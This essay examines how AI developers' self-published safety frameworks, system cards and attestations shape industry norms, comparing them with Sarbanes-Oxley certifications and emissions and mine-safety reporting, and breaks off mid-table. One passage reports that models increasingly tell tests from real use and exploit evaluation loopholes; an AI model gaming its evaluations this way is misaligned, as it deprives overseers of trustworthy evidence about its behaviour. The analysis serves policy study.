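# How self-reported compliance changes what AI developers treat as the norm

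## What AI companies report about themselves, and what counts as a norm

Self-reporting is a company's own account of whether it meets a standard, whoever wrote the standard. Banks, mines and chemical plants have done it for decades. The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, now do it too, mostly against standards they wrote themselves. OpenAI, for example, decides which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests its own models for them and publishes the results. California and the European Union have since made parts of this arrangement legally binding, but they left much of the drafting to the companies.

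It is unclear how self-reported compliance affects developers' conduct over time. A public promise is awkward to break and gives rivals something to match. But it may also fix the standard at whatever level companies already found convenient, or companies may learn that a tidy document will be accepted in place of the promised conduct. Sociologists, lawyers and economists have argued about this in other industries since the 1970s, and their disagreement is useful because they predict different observable outcomes.

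### The documents

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it will test for and limit severe risks from its AI models. Under most of these policies, if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. Meta, for instance, commits to stop developing a model that reaches the company's "critical" risk threshold if it cannot reduce the risk. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and surveyed them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

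A *system card* (some companies say "model card") is the report a company publishes with a model on its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, that such models, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

Companies publish a system card when they launch a model. A *risk report* is a periodic report in which a company assesses the overall risk from its models, including those used only inside the company. Anthropic publishes such reports. California law requires something similar of large developers, which must send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

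A *compliance framework* is a document that a company writes to satisfy a statute, separate from its voluntary safety framework. Anthropic has both a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it started voluntarily, and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California law.

Last, an *attestation* is a signed or formal statement that a company has met a requirement. For example, the chief executive of an American listed company signs a certificate about the company's accounts and controls. An AI developer makes an attestation when it formally declares that it followed its own framework before a release.

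These documents can fail in different ways. A framework is mostly a promise about the future, so its usual weakness is vagueness. A system card is mostly a statement of fact, but a company can publish it late or leave things out. An attestation is a short claim, so it can be false outright.

### From a voluntary card to a legal duty

A group made up largely of Google researchers proposed the first of these reports, the model card, in 2019. Developers would attach a short sheet to each trained model, stating its purpose and how well it worked for different groups of people. The proposal did not focus on catastrophic risks. Five years later, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) listed model cards and system cards among half a dozen established forms of documentation, and wanted companies to use them to report on weapons, cyberattacks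 and deception.

The first safety framework appeared in September 2023. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies pledged to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, described most risk management as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn parts of it into law.

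Kodama and Chen (2026) describe the rules in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how a developer can comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories have had to follow it since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and keep to it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California generally allows fifteen days. It took a little over three years to get from the first voluntary framework to a set of statutes built around the same kind of document.

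### Three senses of "norm"

People use the word "norm" to mean what developers commonly do, what others expect of them, or what the law requires, and these often differ. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), one of the founding papers of the modern sociology of organisations, Meyer and Rowan similarly distinguished prevailing behaviour from social rules. They noted that people may simply take a rule for granted or may back it with public opinion or the force of law.

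Publishing a safety framework is a norm in all three senses, to different degrees. Twenty companies had pledged to publish one and METR found twelve frameworks, so at the end of 2025 at least eight companies had not done what was expected of them. The legal norm in California covers fewer developers than the Seoul pledge did, but it has heavier consequences for those it covers. Kodama and Chen explain that a company's commitments in its own framework become binding, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The statute lists the topics a framework must cover, but the company supplies most of the content, so a developer that rewrites its framework also rewrites part of its own legal duty.

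A norm can become entrenched or erode over time, and outsiders can look for signs of either. *Entrenchment* means that a practice spreads, becomes more specific and gets harder to drop. *Erosion* means that it becomes vaguer or rarer, happens later, or gets easier to drop.

| What to look at | Signs of entrenchment | Signs of erosion |
|---|---|---|
| How many companies do it | Newcomers adopt the practice, and a company that drops it has to explain itself | Companies stop without comment, or newcomers never start |
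| How specific and strict the text is | Named tests, numbers, "we will" | "We may", "where appropriate", new exceptions |
| How promptly reports appear | With the model, or before it | Weeks after release, or only for some models |
| Whether the company follows the rule | It delays or changes a release because of the rule | It waives the rule, or rewrites it shortly before it would apply |

The most important kind of exception is the *competitor clause*, a term that lets a company relax a safeguard, or judge a risk acceptable, based on what its rivals do. Under such a clause, one developer's lapse can permit another to lower its own standards.

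The signs can conflict. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a procedure for changing the policy, but only eight include conditions for halting development, so a practice can spread faster than its most demanding parts. Developers can also loosen a framework without weakening the norm, since they wrote the early ones with little experience and some of the tests they named may have measured nothing useful. The last row of the table matters most and is also the hardest for outsiders to fill in.

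### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many offices, policies and procedures because the surrounding society regards them as proper. An organisation that has them gains legitimacy and resources, and becomes more likely to survive whether or not its work improves. Earlier theory held that companies, schools and hospitals adopt formal structures to coordinate their work. Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why researchers kept finding that the work was done in some other way.

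General rules fit particular jobs badly, so an organisation that enforced them closely would mostly generate a public record of its own inconsistencies. Organisations instead keep the formal structure, let staff work informally, and avoid examining results too closely. In Meyer and Rowan's words, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." This gap between what an organisation's documents say and what it does, or between what it does and the result intended, is called *decoupling*. It doesn't require anyone to lie, and Meyer and Rowan thought that the staff of such organisations often work hard, in good faith, to make things come out right behind the scenes.

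If Meyer and Rowan are correct, organisations in the same industry will have similar formal structures but quite varied practices. Twelve frameworks with much the same headings would then be unsurprising, and would be little evidence of what happens inside twelve laboratories. Meyer and Rowan also give a reason to expect decoupling to vary between industries. Customers and governments can inspect a car much more easily than what a high school has taught a graduate. Decoupling should be modest where outsiders can examine the output, as with injuries in a mine, and severe where they cannot, as with a climate target for 2050.

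The second half of that definition comes from Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). They argued that scholars had focused on the gap between policy and practice and overlooked a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends, in which an organisation follows its policy but doesn't get the intended result. They expected this gap to make internal structures more complicated, keep the organisation constantly reforming itself, and draw resources away from its core goals. An AI company that revises its framework every year may be learning or may be in this state of permanent reform, and the number of revisions doesn't show which.

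Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argued that efforts to make companies comply with a sustainability standard can make the standard less effective at achieving its goals. Such standards, which include the labels on timber, fish and coffee, operate in what he called opaque fields, where observers struggle to see what companies do, trace causes and measure results. Because cheating is easy in these fields, the people who run a standard write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. But such rules suit varied local conditions badly and discourage companies from using their own judgement. Wijen's argument is conceptual, and the research he cites on whether such standards work is mixed, with findings that range from clear benefit to no benefit or harm.

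AI testing looks like an opaque field in his sense. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company could therefore run every test in its framework exactly as written and still not learn how the model will behave once customers have it. Rost (2026) goes further in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, arguing that disclosure stops working as a remedy once the system under scrutiny can game its own evaluation. Rost acknowledges that this is a hypothesis based on a single author's ratings of six arrangements. The problem with tests is enough on its own to make means-ends decoupling a concern even for an honest developer.

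### Audit as ritual, and law that copies its subjects

The natural response to decoupling is to bring in outside reviewers, and the standard warning about that response is Power's *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997), subtitled "Rituals of Verification". Power described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when audits of hospitals, teaching, technology and environmental performance joined the older financial kind. Power argued that the demand for audits came from a political wish for accountability and control, and that it exceeded what auditors could deliver. Organisations meanwhile reshaped their work so that auditors could check it, which sometimes made the work worse. On this view, outside reviews of AI companies should reliably produce more records and more internal procedure, but separate evidence is needed to show that they improve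 knowledge of the risk.

Courts can make a related mistake. *Legal endogeneity* is the process by which practices that companies devised become the legal standard for judging them. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested this idea in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 American federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Employers had responded to anti-discrimination law by creating grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. These became symbols of compliance, first inside the organisations and eventually in court, where judges came to infer fair treatment from the mere presence of the procedures. This deference grew over the period and was most likely when the plaintiffs had little power and when the judge had to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe.

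That last finding should worry anyone who expects courts to assess an AI company's internal safety decisions. If the pattern holds for AI companies too, judges and regulators will treat a published framework as evidence of reasonable care without asking whether it reduced any risk.

SB 53 differs from those cases because it makes the company's own text part of the standard from the start. The employers faced an outside standard, and their procedures gradually took its place. SB 53's form of endogeneity is more open, and it can also lead to stricter requirements, because a prosecutor can hold a company to a promise stricter than anything legislators would have imposed.

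### Reasons to expect improvement

Unlike the accounts so far, *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), argues that a gap between a company's words and its conduct is not always a defect. In their view, a company that announces an ideal it does not yet meet creates a resource for change, because others can now hold it to that ideal. Strict consistency also has a drawback, since a company that may promise only what it already does will promise very little.

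Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen later became more careful about the mechanism. *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021) borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in saying something and the effect it has on those who hear it. Announcing a recycling policy is already an act of commitment, but whether anyone recycles depends on how employees, customers and critics respond, which the speaker does not control. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) is a rejoinder, part of which is more pessimistic. It argues that lofty talk first attracts scrutiny from a company's own members, and that if managers merely keep repeating it, those members disengage.

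In the cases, we should therefore expect ambitious promises to improve a company's conduct where someone keeps reminding the company of them, and to lose their influence where nobody does. For example, a climate target that campaigners and investors persistently press the company to meet should do better than an identical target without that pressure.

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, made the corresponding case for AI. They argued that reporting would expose developers to scrutiny from governments, independent experts and one another, which would give less cautious developers a reason to adopt the others' best practices. The mechanism is plausible, but they did not test whether it works.

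Economists have a different argument for optimism that does not depend on anyone's ideals. It goes back to Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*. In a simple example, sellers have products with safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each seller can prove its score at no cost or stay silent, but cannot lie.

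1. Buyers who hear nothing assume the average, 50. Every seller above 50 therefore gains by publishing.
2. Buyers notice, and conclude that a silent seller must be below 50. The average of the silent group is now 25, so every seller above 25 publishes.
3. The same reasoning brings the assumed score of a silent seller down to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, until only the very worst has nothing to gain by speaking.

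Economists call this unravelling. In Milgrom's version, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product. Where the argument holds, a law requiring disclosure adds little, because sellers disclose anyway.

Grossman and Milgrom's argument holds only under certain conditions, and most of them are hard to meet in AI. Outsiders must be able to check a company's claim, but they can seldom rerun a test on a version of the model that predates its safeguards. They must also know that the company has the information, but a missing result may mean that nobody ran the test. And they must care enough to assume the worst when a company reports nothing. So if Grossman and Milgrom are right about the mechanism, we would expect companies to report fully and early on whatever others can verify, such as scores on public benchmarks or measured emissions, and patchily on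 the rest.

### When misreporting pays

Unravelling rules out lying by assumption. Once a company can lie, a simple condition describes when it has a financial reason to:

*g* > *p*(*F* + *R*)

Here *g* is what the company gains by misreporting, *p* is the chance that someone detects it, *F* is the fine and *R* is the monetary value of the lost reputation. Misreporting pays when the gain is larger than the total penalty (*F* + *R*) multiplied by the chance of detection.

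Suppose a model fails a safety test, and falsely reporting a pass would save the company a month's delay worth $20 million. The chance of detection is 10%, the fine is $1 million and the damage to the company's reputation would cost $50 million. The fine matches California's maximum for one violation, but the other numbers are invented. The expected penalty is 0.1 × $51 million, or $5.1 million, so the company would expect to gain by lying. Doubling the fine would raise the expected penalty by only $100,000, while raising the chance of detection to 40% would bring it to $20.4 million, slightly more than the company would save. With figures like these, an employee willing to speak up deters lying more than a larger fine does, because detection becomes more likely. This is one reason to take seriously the whistleblower protections that Kodama and Chen describe in both the Californian and the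 European rules.

The condition treats a company as a single calculating actor, but the well-meaning staff in Meyer and Rowan's account never make this calculation. It also makes the quantities look more fixed than they are. *R* depends on what others expect. Exposure does a company serious harm if customers and governments assume full and honest reporting, but little harm if every developer trims its reports. Each company that gets away with trimming reduces the harm exposure would do to the next.

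*p* depends on the wording of the promise. An outsider might catch a company that promised a named test by a certain date and skipped it, but a company that promised "appropriate evaluations" has made almost no commitment that it could be caught breaking. A developer that fears the penalty can therefore be honest, lie, or write promises it cannot break. Larger fines make the last option more attractive, so a framework's wording deserves the closest reading just after a law has attached fines to it.

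## How Sarbanes-Oxley made executives certify their own controls

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law, requires executives of public companies to sign statements about their companies' accounts and the systems that produce them. Congress passed it after accounting scandals brought down Enron, WorldCom and other companies and harmed thousands of shareholders and employees. It is one of the most studied laws that make companies report on themselves. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of it in *SOX after Ten Years*, and many more have appeared since.

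Accountants call these systems internal controls. One example is a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also send it. A *material weakness* is a flaw in these controls serious enough that a major misstatement could go uncaught. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, notes in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that management cannot call its controls effective if they have even one material weakness.

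The Act required companies to disclose material weaknesses in their controls, but it didn't directly order them to improve those controls, although people often assume it did. A 1977 law already required adequate controls, and Coates and Srinivasan point out that Sarbanes-Oxley left that duty unchanged. A company can keep a material weakness for years as long as it discloses it. Congress relied on investors and lawsuits to press companies to fix their weaknesses, so the Act is a useful test of how much disclosure can achieve.

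### Who signs what

For an American company, the main provisions work like this:

| Section | Who acts, and when | What they state | Which public companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Chief executive and finance chief, every quarter | The report contains no material misstatement that they know of; they have evaluated the controls; they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious flaws | All |
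| 906 | The same two officers, with the same reports | The report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances | All |
| 404(a) | Management, once a year | Whether the controls over financial reporting were effective at year-end | All |
| 404(b) | The outside auditor, once a year | The auditor's own opinion on those controls | Mostly larger and longer-listed ones |

Section 906 is similar to section 302, but it is a criminal statute. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it is false faces up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison. The limits rise to $5 million and twenty years if the officer does so "willfully", though the Act doesn't define how that differs from doing so knowingly.

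The auditor's opinion under section 404(b) is the only one of these duties with large exemptions. In late 2026, it doesn't apply to companies whose publicly held shares are worth less than $75 million, or less than $700 million if annual revenue is under $100 million. "Emerging growth companies", which have revenue below $1.235 billion, are also exempt for at most five years after listing.

A chief executive with 200 subsidiaries can't personally check their books, so many companies use *sub-certifications*, which are internal versions of the same certificate. For example, a plant's finance manager signs a statement each quarter that the plant's figures are accurate and its controls worked, and lists any exceptions. The head of the division collects these statements and signs a similar one for the division, and so on up to the two officers who sign for the whole company. The Act doesn't require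 sub-certifications, but companies use them because the officers want some basis for their own signatures.

The practice can help, because a manager who has to sign by name has a reason to check. It can also become a way to pass blame down. If the law punishes officers only for what they knew, clean certificates from their subordinates are useful to them whether or not anyone checked anything. Managers also have a reason to sign without comment, because listing an exception makes trouble for everyone above them.

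### Personal liability and the HealthSouth trial

HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama, overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion over several years. In 2003 federal prosecutors charged its founder, Richard Scrushy, who became the first chief executive charged with false certification under the Act. All five people who had served as the company's finance chief pleaded guilty, and prosecutors called former finance chiefs to testify that Scrushy had directed the fraud. The defence argued that the finance chiefs had run the fraud themselves and hidden it from him. In June 2005 the jury acquitted Scrushy on every count.

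The trial exposed a weakness in the design. Supporters of the certificate had expected it to end the excuse that the boss didn't know, but certifying a false report is a crime only if the signer knows it is false, so ignorance remained a defence. Still, one trial proves little, and the jurors may simply have distrusted witnesses who hoped for lighter sentences. The charge worked better against Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, who was closer to the figures and pleaded guilty to false certification. Scrushy eventually lost a civil suit brought for shareholders, and in 2009 an Alabama judge ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

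The wider record also suggests signing added little legal risk. Coates and Srinivasan found no evident rise in officers' liability despite section 302. They also reviewed all 1,293 corporate rulings by Delaware courts from 2002 to 2012. Only fifteen mentioned the Act, and none held a director liable for failing to meet its standards.

The Act may even have protected executives from losing their jobs. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied companies that had restated their earnings, which means publishing corrections to accounts they had already issued. Some of these companies were temporarily exempt from one of the Act's key provisions, for largely arbitrary reasons. After the Act, exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace their chief executive following a restatement, while companies subject to every provision became 26% less likely to do so. Boards apparently treated compliance with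 the law as a sign that the chief executive was not to blame. Judges reasoned similarly about grievance procedures in the cases that Edelman and colleagues studied.

### How often companies admit to weak controls

It is hard to measure how honestly companies report their weaknesses, because an unreported weakness leaves no public trace. To address this problem, Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. They examined the control reports that the companies had filed with the original, wrong accounts. Every company in the sample had weak controls at the time, so all of those reports should have disclosed them.

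Only 32.4% of the companies had admitted to weaknesses in their controls. The rest, along with their auditors, had reported that the controls were effective. Rice and Weber also found that the share admitting to weaknesses fell over time, so experience with the rules did not make the reports more reliable. A 2023 study that GAO describes found that auditors had given an adverse opinion on controls, during the misstatement or the year before, at 34% of companies whose accounts later proved unreliable.

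Some of these companies surely didn't know about their weaknesses, but ignorance doesn't easily explain which ones failed to disclose them. Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to disclose, as were larger companies and those that paid their auditor more for non-audit services. Companies in poor financial health disclosed more often, and so did those with new managers or a new auditor, who could presumably blame their predecessors.

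The result for companies seeking capital is the reverse of what Grossman and Milgrom's unravelling argument would predict, since these companies should be the keenest to prove their quality to investors. But outsiders can't verify a company's claim that its controls are effective. A weak company can make the same claim as a strong one, and investors may not learn the difference until a restatement.

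Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies whose weak controls never led to a restatement. If companies that report a weakness tend to fix it before it leads to a restatement, many of them never enter the sample, and 32.4% understates how often companies in general disclose weak controls. The figure is a better measure of how often companies with weak controls warned investors before a restatement.

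### When candour costs more than silence

Rice and Weber then worked with Biyu Wu on *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), which examined whether companies were penalized for not reporting weak controls. It covers 659 companies that restated their financial results between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 of them had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not. When they restated, 314 of the 525 conceded that their controls had been weak all along.

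The researchers compared what happened to the two groups afterwards, allowing for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction. Companies that had given a warning generally fared worse:

- Enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, was about 6% more likely.
- Class-action lawsuits were 5% to 10% more likely.
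- A change of chief executive or finance chief within a year was 15% to 26% more likely.
- A change of auditor was 6% to 9% more likely.

The pattern held even in cases with evidence of deliberate misstatement. Rice, Weber and Wu's explanation is that once a company has disclosed a weakness, it can't later claim its managers were unaware of it. The company's own report also gives regulators and plaintiffs a starting point for a case.

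For the misreporting condition, the penalty for falsely reporting controls as "effective" looks close to zero. Let *d* be the immediate loss from disclosing a weakness, *q* the chance of a later restatement, and *C* and *S* the penalties after a restatement for a company that disclosed the weakness and one that stayed silent. The expected loss is then *d* + *qC* for the company that discloses and *qS* for the one that stays silent. If *C* is at least as large as *S*, disclosing leads to the larger loss whatever the value of *q*.

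Disclosing a weakness can still cost a company less than silence if it leads the company to repair the weakness, because a restatement then becomes less likely. Suppose that *d* is $1 million, *C* is $22 million, *S* is $20 million and *q* is 20% (all invented numbers). Without a repair, disclosure costs $5.4 million and silence costs $4 million. If disclosure prompts a repair that halves the chance of a restatement, it costs $3.2 million plus the price of the repair. But a company could also repair the weakness and say nothing, which would cost $2 million plus the price of the repair. Management's assessment describes the controls as they stand at year-end, so management may not have to report a weakness repaired before then.

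Investors also reward clean reports on a company's controls. In studies that Coates and Srinivasan collected, share prices fell by about 0.95% when companies disclosed a material weakness, and the return that shareholders demanded rose by 0.93 percentage points. That return fell by 1.51 points after companies repaired their controls, and by 1.16 points for companies that looked likely to have weaknesses but received a clean opinion. Investors can't reliably tell whether a clean report was earned, lucky or false.

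Auditors may face similar pressure. In *Don't make me look bad*, Cowle and Rowe (2019) examined whether clients avoid auditors who report material weaknesses, and concluded that the audit market penalizes auditors for doing their job.

If admitting weak controls hurts a company and staying silent has almost no consequences, one would expect companies to start reporting effective controls by default. Auditors' reports fit that prediction. Auditors gave adverse opinions on controls at 16.9% of the companies they had to assess in 2005, and at 2.4% in 2010. Better controls would produce the same decline, however, and regulators were unsure which explanation was right. Rice and Weber found that disclosure fell even among companies with known weaknesses, which suggests that at least part of the decline came from companies disclosing less.

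The evidence on penalties is limited because companies that gave warnings may have had deeper problems that the researchers' adjustments missed, and regulators may have been punishing those problems. In a study that the American Accounting Association (2017) publicised, auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of 127 frauds, and these warnings predicted the discovery of fraud within three years. Matthew Ege, one of the study's authors, suggested that this might be why companies are reluctant to give them.

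### Better accounts all the same

The control reports were unreliable as warnings, but the accounts themselves seem to have improved, and Coates and Srinivasan found a good deal of evidence for this. Companies can make their profits look better by adjusting accruals, the estimates that determine which year a gain or loss falls in. This kind of manipulation rose steadily from 1987 to 2002 and then dropped sharply, partly because some companies began adjusting their real spending instead to reach a profit target. The share of exposed frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% to 24%. Restatements surged after the Act and then fell, and the later ones tended to involve smaller sums and were more often honest mistakes.

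One study found that before 2002, companies that saw a competitor restate its accounts became more likely to adopt similar bad practices, presumably because they had learned what others were getting away with. This copying appears to have stopped after 2002, and the researchers conjecture that tougher enforcement was the reason.

It is hard to credit the Act with all of this, because it applied to nearly every large public company at once and left no comparable group without it. Stock exchanges also tightened their rules at about the same time, and Enron's collapse would have frightened boards even without the Act. The most convincing studies therefore compare companies on either side of a cut-off. Companies just above the $75 million threshold, which had to comply with section 404 in 2004, reported more conservative profits and paid 86% more in audit fees than companies just below it. Similarly,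 when an older rule required American banks to start reporting on their internal controls after 1992, the sums they set aside for bad loans became better predictors of their actual loan losses.

These findings are compatible with the studies of silence. Executives who know they must certify their controls in March may spend the autumn fixing problems they would be embarrassed to disclose. Conduct then improves, but investors learn little from the certificate, because companies file the same statement whether or not they fixed anything. Disclosure can also prompt repairs, though it doesn't guarantee them. Of 733 companies that disclosed a material weakness in the three years to 2006, 59% had corrected it within a year, but 30% were still reporting the same weakness after three years.

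Companies gave a similar account when GAO surveyed them in 2013. About 80% thought the auditor's check had improved their controls, but only 30% thought it had raised investors' confidence. Coates and Srinivasan declined to say whether the Act had been worth its cost. The direct costs were easy to count, but the benefits and side effects were far harder to estimate, and the research gave most people who already had a view little reason to change it.

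### The 2007 retreat from checklists

The costs were highest at the start. America's thousand largest companies spent an average of $5.9 million each on section 404 in the first year. The Act had created a new regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Its first standard for section 404(b), issued in 2004, led to long, detailed reviews. Auditors traced transactions through company systems in "walk-throughs", and companies complained that much of the work was pointless.

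In June 2007 the board replaced that standard with Auditing Standard No. 5. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the board was responding to the audits' cost and to complaints about them. Under the new standard, auditors were to work from the top down and focus on the controls whose failure would matter most. They could do less at small companies, rely more on other people's testing, and use simpler methods than the walk-throughs. Most companies in a later SEC survey said the changes had cut costs by a quarter or more. Audit fees also came to track a client's risk of fraud more closely, which suggests that auditors were considering risk, not simply cutting their hours.

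Eighteen years later, critics were making the same complaint. Cunningham (2025) told Congress that companies may build controls "optimized for auditability rather than effectiveness", and that a culture of documentation distracts from the real goal of fair accounts. Power made much the same criticism of auditing in the 1990s. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing the company's controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and that its audit fees had more than tripled, to about $3 million. The board replied that its standard had not changed since 2007. Both may be right, because the standard allows judgement but an auditor who expects an inspection has good reason to document everything.

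Bear Stearns received a clean report from its auditor on January 28, 2008, during the financial crisis, and failed on March 14. The audit was not necessarily bad, because an auditor certifies accounts and controls and does not promise that a bank will survive. The episode may be a case of means-ends decoupling, in which everyone completes the required procedure but investors don't get the protection they thought it gave them. Company directors have similarly told researchers that focusing on compliance left less attention for managing risk.

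### What happens without the auditor's check

If executives' own certifications were enough, an auditor's check of the controls would make little difference. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated what exempting small companies from that check had saved and cost. According to the legal site freewritings.law (2018), the paper compared how much audit fees rose at exempt and non-exempt companies from 2003 to 2014.

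Between 2007 and 2014, exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees. Ge and colleagues compare these savings with two costs. Companies that misreported their controls failed to repair them and performed worse as a result, at a cost of $719 million. Investors also learned of the weaknesses late, which delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value. The $935 million is mostly a transfer, since people who sold their shares before the news gained what the buyers lost, but the $719 million alone exceeds the savings. The companies' apparent failure to repair their controls is also evidence against the idea that companies fix weaknesses without disclosing them.

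Other studies are more favorable to self-assessment. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* examined companies worth less than $150 million. When the smallest of them had to start assessing their own controls, without an auditor's opinion, their risk of material misstatement fell more than it did at slightly larger companies whose auditors already checked their controls. In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with revenue under $100 million from the auditor's check. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2019, revised 2024), in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, found no measurable decline in those companies' controls or accounts afterwards.

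Small companies do not always claim that their controls are effective, either. For the 2021 financial year, Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* found that 23.7% of management-only reports were adverse, compared with 5.8% of auditors' reports. More than half of the companies filing a management report for the first time admitted that their controls were ineffective. Small companies do have weaker controls, so the gap is little evidence of who is more honest. But the default answer evidently depends on the company. Most of these small companies blamed a shortage of trained accounting staff, which is probably not very embarrassing to admit when so many others report it too.

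The evidence on restatements is also mixed. According to SEC figures that GAO cites, 2.5% of small exempt companies made a material restatement each year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.7% of the mid-sized companies that had the auditor's check. The rate was 4% among emerging growth companies, which are exempt and mostly young. The check may matter most at companies that are still building their finance departments.

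In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from needing an auditor's opinion on their controls. *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would sort public companies into two main tiers and require the opinion only in the upper one. The SEC estimates that 80.8% of companies filing on domestic forms would be in the lower tier, according to the law firm Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. Those companies account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares, so most of investors' money would remain in companies that still need the auditor's opinion.

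Comments closed on July 20. According to a summary by the accounting firm Schneider Downs, supporters said that the old thresholds were out of date and that companies could spend the fees on growth. Opponents cited Ge and colleagues and predicted that companies would fix weak controls more slowly. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected that Congress had designed the exemption for emerging companies to be temporary, and that the SEC would make it the permanent default for most of the market. At the end of October 2026, the plan was still a proposal.

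Executives would keep signing certifications under sections 302 and 906. Management would also still assess its own controls, as the accounting firm Weaver explains in *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*. According to the law firm Proskauer in *SEC Proposes Significant Overhaul of Filer Status Framework*, a company would be in the upper tier only if it had both at least $2 billion of shares in public hands and at least 60 consecutive months as a public reporting company. A newly listed company of any size, including an AI developer, could therefore go five years without an outside opinion on its controls.

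## Whether emissions and mine-safety reports changed conduct

Sarbanes-Oxley left researchers with few unaffected companies for comparison. Some environmental and safety mandates are easier to study because they covered certain companies but not similar ones, and because they dealt with injuries or tons of carbon dioxide, which are easier to count than weaknesses in a company's controls. Meyer and Rowan would expect little decoupling in these cases.

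Researchers usually estimate the effect of a reporting rule with a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose emissions fall by 12% at companies under a new rule and by 4% at similar companies outside it (invented numbers). The researcher assumes that emissions in the first group would have fallen by about 4% anyway, and attributes the other 8 percentage points to the rule. The method fails if emissions in the two groups were already changing at different rates, or if something else affected only one group at the same time.

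### Four mandates

Twenty-nine miners died in April 2010 when methane and coal dust exploded at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine. According to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site, the mine had received more than 600 safety citations in the previous 18 months. A senator from the state responded by adding a provision to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial reform. Mine owners registered with the SEC now have to include their citations and injuries in their quarterly and annual reports, and to file a separate notice whenever they receive an "imminent danger" order. The mine-safety regulator already published all of this on its website. Hans Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners don't report to the SEC. Their business school describes the results in Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*

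The British rule also repackaged information that was already public. Since late 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. A European register already gave emissions for individual industrial sites, but readers had to work out which company owned each site. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) matched sites to their owners for 24 British companies and 104 listed companies in other EU countries, covering 2009 to 2018.

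Most of the information from the American emissions programme was new. In 2010 more than 6,200 industrial sites, which emitted about half of the country's greenhouse gases, began measuring their emissions for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency published the first figures in January 2012. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared American sites with Canadian ones, which had been publishing their emissions for years.

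China's rule was the vaguest. According to HKUST's *CSR When Companies Pay and Society Benefits* (2019), a requirement introduced in 2008 made companies in two stock-exchange indexes start publishing reports on their social responsibility work. They didn't have to spend anything on that work. In *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities*, Chen, Hung and Wang (2018) examined the companies' profits and pollution in the cities the rule affected most.

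| Study | Who had to report | Compared with | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Christensen and colleagues | US mine owners registered with the SEC | Mines with other owners | Citations down 11%, injuries down 13% | Productivity down 0.9% |
| Downar and colleagues | Listed UK companies | Listed companies elsewhere in the EU | Emissions down about 8% | No significant change in gross margins |
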